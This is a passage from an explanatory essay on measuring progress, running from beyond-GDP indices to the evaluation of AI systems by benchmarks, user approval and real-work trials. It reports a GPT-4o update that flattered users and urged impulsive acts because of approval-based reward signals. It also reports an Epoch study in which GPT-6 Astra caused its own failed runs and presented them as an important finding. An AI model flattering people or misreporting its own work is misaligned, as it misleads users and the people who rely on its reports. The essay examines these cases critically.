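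UNDP also introduced a Nature Relationship Index but kept it separate from the Human Development Index. Countries with low and very high human development score almost the same on the nature index, at 0.62 and 0.61, so adding it as a fourth component of the Human Development Index would have narrowed the gap between rich and poor countries' scores even though people's lives were no different.

### One index for each school of ethics

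If the weights depend on values and people's values differ, no single index can satisfy everyone. Fleurbaey proposes publishing several, one for each reasonable school of thought. Each index would describe society as that school's followers see it and come with a matching dashboard. He excludes views that are inconsistent or rest on principles such as racism or sexism, and names four main schools.

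Egalitarians would measure people's living conditions, for example by equivalent income, and give priority to the worse off. Fleurbaey suggests the formula

W = ((u₁^(1−ρ) + … + uₙ^(1−ρ)) / n)^(1/(1−ρ))

Each u is one person's living conditions, and ρ is the degree of aversion to inequality. W is the level that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. When ρ is 0, W is the ordinary average, and as ρ rises, W moves towards the level of the worst-off person.

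Libertarians would compare what people have after taxes and benefits with what they earned in the market, and look at whoever keeps the smallest share. Meritocrats care about opportunities, so they would replace each person's result with the average for everyone from the same background. This ignores differences between people from the same background, because meritocrats hold people responsible for them. Fleurbaey groups capability theorists with meritocrats because the measures they propose are similar. Utilitarians would add up people's welfare, most simply by taking average life satisfaction.

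Suppose Maya earns £10,000 a year and Tom, who comes from the same background, earns £50,000. The government then taxes Tom £10,000 a year and gives it to Maya. Assume that nobody's earnings or health change, and that each doubling of income adds half a point to life satisfaction.

| Index | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian (ρ = 2) | £16,700 | £26,700 |
| Libertarian (smallest share of earnings kept) | 100% | 80% |
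| Meritocratic (average for their background) | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| Utilitarian (average life satisfaction) | 6.58 | 6.75 |

Egalitarians and utilitarians would say the policy made things better, libertarians would say it made things worse, and meritocrats would consider it irrelevant. Publishing all four figures would show the public that the disagreement is about values, since everyone agrees on what happened to Maya and Tom.

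Publishing four indices would not tell the government whether to keep the tax. By Fleurbaey's own argument, a government that decides consistently is following one ranking, so it can't follow all four. Ministers would also be tempted to quote whichever index had risen. Publishing several indices is a good way to inform a public debate, but someone still has to settle it, normally through elections.

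### *Counting What Counts*

The United Nations has recently tried to agree on what should replace GDP as the main measure of progress. In the 2024 Pact for the Future, member states asked for a limited number of indicators that would "complement and go beyond" GDP, suit every country and remain under national control. The Secretary-General appointed 14 experts in May 2025, with the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig as co-chairs, and they published their report in May 2026.

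The group proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators in four parts:

- **Foundational principles** (5 indicators) covers peace, human rights and respect for the planet, with figures such as deaths in conflict and greenhouse gas emissions.
- **Current well-being** (14) includes household income, healthy life expectancy, homicides, life satisfaction and loneliness.
- **Equity and inclusion** (6) includes poverty, income inequality and the wealth share of the richest 1 percent.
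- **Sustainability and resilience** (6) covers what a country passes on to the future, from buildings and machinery to natural resources and trust between people.

Nearly half of the indicators come from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, so many countries already collect data for them. But the group admits that a dashboard can't show whether a country is better off overall when one indicator improves and another gets worse. It therefore also recommends developing a few headline indices, and describes two possibilities.

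One starts with average household income after taxes and benefits, and adjusts it for inequality. The typical level of inequality across countries in a base year serves as the reference. Countries that are more equal than this get a higher figure, and countries that are less equal get a lower one. The group leaves the exact formula open. A simple version uses the Gini index, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same income to 1 when one person has everything:

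adjusted income = income × (1 − Gini) / (1 − reference Gini)

With a reference Gini of 0.4, a country with an average income of $30,000 and a Gini of 0.30 gets an adjusted income of $35,000. A country with an average income of $35,000 and a Gini of 0.46 gets $31,500, so the adjustment reverses their ranking.

The other index makes further deductions for poor results in areas such as health and the environment. If people in the more equal country died unusually young and the index deducted 20 percent for this, the country's figure would fall from $35,000 to $28,000, again below the other country's. The deductions should reflect how much people would give up for better health or cleaner air. Researchers have estimated this for life expectancy, but not yet for several of the other goods. As the group describes it, the method only penalises results below a benchmark, so a country already above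 it would gain nothing by improving further.

This second index resembles Fleurbaey's equivalent income, and he advised the group. The members still could not agree on either index. Bizikova and Adhikari reviewed 13 responses to the report and found the same division among commentators. Some think only a single number can compete with GDP, while others think reducing welfare to one figure defeats the purpose of moving beyond GDP. The Club of Rome's *Moving beyond GDP is no longer a rhetorical ambition* argues that the group should not have avoided an overall index just because experts dispute the methods.

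Governments are divided too. The United Nations (2026) received more than 160 submissions for a paper it circulated to member states in September. Some respondents favoured no headline number, some favoured a few, and others favoured a single index. Talks resumed on 10 November under Spain and Malaysia and are meant to lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

### The defence of GDP

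GDP has survived decades of criticism partly because it is convenient. Governments calculate this single figure by shared rules and usually publish it every quarter, whereas the data for several indicators on the UN dashboard are two to four years old. The number of alternatives may also have helped. *Building consensus on societal wellbeing* (2025) counts several hundred and attributes GDP's continued dominance to their variety.

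A stronger defence of GDP is that it correlates with most of the things its critics want to measure. In *Economic growth is enough and only economic growth is enough*, Pritchett and Lewis (2022, revised March 2026) built an index of the basics of material life. From 22 groups of statistics on living conditions, health, education and the environment, they kept the 14 most closely related to the rest, including nutrition, shelter and life expectancy. GDP per person accounted for 81 percent of the variation in this index across 167 countries. No country with GDP per person of about $2,000 or less scored above 42 out of 100, and none with $27,000 or more scored below 74.

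To test the result, they then created 100,000 indices, each combining one randomly chosen indicator from each of seven areas of life with random weights, and looked for the index least related to GDP. GDP still accounted for 33 percent of the differences in that index, which gave about a third of its weight to air pollution and only 1 percent to extreme poverty. When the seven indicators had equal weights, the lowest share GDP accounted for was 63 percent.

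This is good evidence that GDP and an elaborate index lead to much the same conclusion in comparisons of very poor countries with rich ones. It also shows that the choice of weights matters less than it seems when the components rise together, since Pritchett and Lewis got almost identical results from equal weights and statistically derived ones.

But they chose their basics because these things go together, which excluded things that don't. GDP accounted for only 11 percent of the differences in mental health, and emissions were worse in richer countries. The gains that go with a higher GDP also shrink as GDP rises. Moving from among the poorest countries to somewhat above the middle goes with a gain of about 32 points on a typical basic, while moving from there to near the top goes with a gain of only about 9. A comparison between countries can't show that growth alone caused the improvement.

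Two measures can be very highly correlated and still differ widely for individual countries. Jones and Klenow's measure of welfare has a correlation of 0.98 with GDP across 13 countries, but the two typically differ by about 35 percent. GDP can therefore be used to tell a poor country from a rich one, but it is a bad guide to whether life is better in France or the United States. The answer to that question depends heavily on the weights, because Americans have more income and the French have more leisure and longer lives.

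### Whether dashboards have changed decisions

Several governments already use broader measures. According to the United Nations, Britain tracks 59 indicators of well-being, and Mexico has matched 21 of the expert group's 31 indicators to its own. Bizikova and Atiq report that Britain began updating a core set every quarter in November 2025, which removes one of GDP's advantages. Britain also gave unpaid care and the gender pay gap more attention in its indicators after the pandemic. These changes in measurement don't show that any minister made a different decision as a result.

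New Zealand is the most promising case. Pritchett's *Economic Growth in Five Figures (one with five variants)* notes that its prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, explicitly rejected GDP growth as her government's objective. Pritchett doesn't object to rich countries making that choice, but thinks growth should remain a central aim for poor ones. Ardern's 2019 "wellbeing budget" put NZ$1.9 billion into mental health, which she would have had little reason to do if she were judging policy by GDP. But a government inquiry had called for better mental health services the year before, so she might have spent the money without any new indicators.

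There is some evidence that a single index can influence policy. Ravallion mentions that UNDP has documented many examples of the Human Development Index affecting policy in developing countries, though UNDP has an obvious interest in finding them. A more convincing test would compare a government's decisions on similar spending proposals before and after it adopted a dashboard, to see whether it began to approve proposals it would once have rejected.

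## Judging AI systems by test scores and user approval

Developers of general AI systems also judge their products by a few numbers. A bank's model makes one kind of prediction, but a chatbot such as ChatGPT drafts letters, writes software and answers questions about illness, so no single label covers everything it does. Developers compare such systems by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, and train them to give answers that users approve of. Both are proxies for how much the systems help people.

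### What a benchmark score shows

GSM8K is a widely used benchmark of maths word problems for schoolchildren. A model's score is its accuracy, measured as the share of its answers that exactly match the right number. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K to separate what researchers want to measure (mathematical reasoning) from the task (the word problems) and the scoring method (exact matching). A high score is good evidence that a model can do school maths, weaker evidence that it reasons well in general, and even weaker evidence that it could do an accountant's job.

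To examine how well researchers justify such claims, Bean and colleagues worked with a team of 29 experts to review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Most designers defined what they were measuring, but 48 percent of the definitions were contested, such as those of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53 percent came with any evidence of construct validity.

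Only 16 percent of the designers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, even though small differences in scores are often due to chance. A model that answers 80 percent of 200 questions correctly has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points either way, so another model that scores 84 percent may be no better.

A benchmark can also test something easier than it appears to. Some designers reuse questions from AIME, a maths competition that bans calculators. Its organisers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score doesn't show how well a model would handle larger ones. Questions can also leak into a model's training data, which is known as contamination. Models do noticeably worse on new questions written to resemble GSM8K's than on the originals, probably because of contamination.

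Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths. Their review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and one expert usually did the main review of each benchmark. A benchmark may also be valid even if its designers never argued that it was. But in its latest benchmark reviews, announced in October 2026, the research group Epoch AI verified only one benchmark, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge four others (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

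### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks are popular for much the same reasons as income. A computer can grade thousands of answers cheaply, every model gets the same questions, and anyone with access to the questions and the model can repeat the test. The public can therefore largely check benchmark results. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions secret to prevent contamination, which occurs when models train on the test questions, but outsiders can't check a score on secret questions.

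People mostly use AI at work for only part of a task, according to polling in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*. Benchmarks that test narrow tasks, such as fixing a bug or solving an equation, may therefore be quite informative for someone who wants help with one step and will check the result, although critics complain that these tests are too narrow.

The best evidence that benchmarks measure something real would be that different tests of the same ability agree. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the reasoning with a latent factor model, which treats each score as partly due to an ability that nobody can observe directly. In its simplest form,

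score = a + b × ability + error

Here a reflects how easy the test is, and b reflects how strongly the score depends on the ability. The error covers luck and anything peculiar to that test. If several maths benchmarks depend on the same ability, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others. Scores on these benchmarks should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of something else.

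Averaging several tests then gives a better measure than any one of them, as it did for the agency choosing between training courses. But if every benchmark uses short-answer questions that a computer can grade, the scores may agree partly because they all measure skill at that kind of question. An average can also hide differences that matter to users. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164, so a programmer who chose by the overall score would have picked the weaker model for the job.

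### Testing models on real work

Epoch AI has tried giving models its own employees' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why benchmark scores can overstate how useful models are. Designers often build benchmarks to track progress over earlier models rather than to compare models with people. They prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to score well on benchmarks.

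For the October 2026 version of the study, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Each task had a rubric listing the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average.

Meeting 65 percent of the requirements doesn't mean the AI systems did 65 percent of the work, because the requirements they met may have been the easy ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Someone who relied on that report would have been worse off than with no report. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

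In November, Hong (2026) published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which covered newer models. Epoch graded the work by hand, and again no model met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two models roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models matched Epoch's standard for contractors when analysing a data centre.

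The gap suggests that the index misses something important about real work, but this kind of test can't measure the gap precisely. With October's 11 tasks, a model could fall 18 points behind by failing completely on two tasks that its rival did perfectly. The tasks also come from a single AI research organisation, and a hospital or law firm might find a different gap.

Epoch's choice of tasks also lowers the average scores, because it leaves out a task that models can already do. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

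Grading with AI models would be faster than grading by hand, and about 17 percent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used AI graders at least in part. But the models in Epoch's November study preferred their own work to better work by people, so they would have been poor graders for this test.

### Solved problems and mathematical understanding

Once models get nearly every question right, a benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. One response is to build benchmarks from problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* discusses one such benchmark, made up of problems from mathematical research. These problems have no published solutions for a model to memorise, and a solution seems valuable whether a person or a model finds it.

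Many mathematicians object to this use of their problems. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). It came a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems, as Howlett reported in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

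In the past, the medallists say, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until a student could learn them from a textbook. An AI company can now announce a solution before anyone has identified the new methods in it or credited the earlier work it draws on. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false results ever faster could damage the way mathematicians develop ideas and train students.

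In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has always changed. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood, so Nguyen sees no harm in building on machine-made proofs that a computer has checked. He adds that a true result can be useful even if nobody understands why it is true.

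The other reply is from M. Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU in Munich, who agrees with the medallists about understanding but thinks they should have criticised their own profession. Universities count papers and citations, and journals compete for results. Doğan finds it strange for a profession to spend decades rewarding output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.

Nguyen makes a good case that proofs have value of their own, but this doesn't make the number of solved problems a good measure of understanding. If machines can solve famous problems with enough computing power, as he expects, a solution is weaker evidence of new insight than it was when only people could find one. The medallists' prediction that AI will damage mathematics is less certain. They offer no data on whether mathematicians learn less from a machine's proof than from a person's. A better test of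 understanding would be whether mathematicians can explain a proof to students and use its methods on other problems, but such a test could take years.

### Training a chatbot on approval

Many qualities people want from a chatbot, such as tact, can't be checked against a correct answer, so developers also use feedback from users, such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

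OpenAI trains its models partly by rating their answers with several reward signals and making highly rated answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with other changes, including some to how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

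Harmless changes can add up. Suppose an AI system's training combines the main signal with a signal for user approval, and someone asks the system about a bad business plan.

| | Main signal | User approval | Combined, approval 20% | Combined, approval 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

If approval has 20 percent of the weight, the candid answer still scores higher. Two changes that each added 20 percentage points to the weight on approval would therefore seem safe when tested separately, but together they would make the flattering answer score higher.

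OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. The model did well on the company's standard tests, but none of them measured flattery. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of users' positive response. The company later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was a weak check because it relied on user approval, as the new reward signal did. If people enjoy flattery, they will click thumbs-up in both training and the trial. The testers could spot the problem because they judged how the model behaved rather than whether they enjoyed it.

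Approval still contains useful information. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because people click it before they know how things will turn out. Someone who gets an encouraging answer about a business plan may approve of it and later lose their savings. By Hausman's standard, their approval is poor evidence of what is good for them, because they lack the relevant facts. In its first statement about the episode, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

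After withdrawing the update, OpenAI began adding tests for flattery and said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics looked good. This gives expert judgement more influence but makes release decisions less open to public scrutiny, since outsiders can't easily check whether a model feels off.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies often infer what users want from how they behave. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or staying on it for at least two minutes. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report.

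*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two sets of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. One set was the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown the person, and the other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read the tweets in random order, without being told which set each came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

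The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the most recent tweets.

| | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Users wanted to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Users wanted to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |

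Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so engagement had some value as a proxy. But they liked the political tweets it chose less than the most recent political tweets, and the ones it chose were much angrier. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm ranked their tweets. That extra time therefore didn't mean that people were seeing more of the political content they wanted.

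Milli and colleagues also worked out what would happen if Twitter ranked tweets by stated preference. They took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and picked the ten that person most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, and made readers happier. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

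A ranking by stated preference might therefore please users while showing them fewer opposing views. In another version, the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. The tie-break added a goal that users' ratings did not include, so someone had to decide that less hostility was better.

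The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study measured their reactions to single tweets, so it can't show whether the algorithm changes people over time. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on political hostility over periods of up to three months.

### What happens to users later

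Researchers can measure what people achieve with a model instead of testing the model or asking people whether they like it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this approach. METR, which evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, and gave each of them eight working hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. People using Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

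Random assignment makes the pilot better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score. But it covered only one task, and the speed of a program is easy to measure. The results don't show whether the participants understood their own solutions, enjoyed the work or could have done it without AI a month later.

Speed also matters little to someone asking a chatbot for advice about a divorce. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. It had already worked with the MIT Media Lab on a randomised trial of how chatbots affect people psychologically. A company could similarly test whether a new version is good for users by randomly assigning people to the old or new version, then asking them months later about their mood, their friendships and whether they regret following the chatbot's advice.

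With about 6,300 people in each group, such a trial would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.05 standard deviations. A trial that size would be expensive for a charity testing cash payments, but it would need only about one in 40,000 of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time of the episode, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Deciding what to ask users is harder. After months of flattery from a chatbot, a user may report high satisfaction because they have come to overrate their own work. Questions about mood would not reveal this, and a capability theorist would also want to know whether the user can still make difficult decisions without the chatbot. Some of this can be tested, for example by asking people to solve a problem unaided, but a company that depends on returning users has little reason to publish a bad result.

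A survey of users would also miss other people the system affects. If a chatbot encourages someone to send a furious message to their sister, the sister bears much of the harm, though she may never have used the chatbot.
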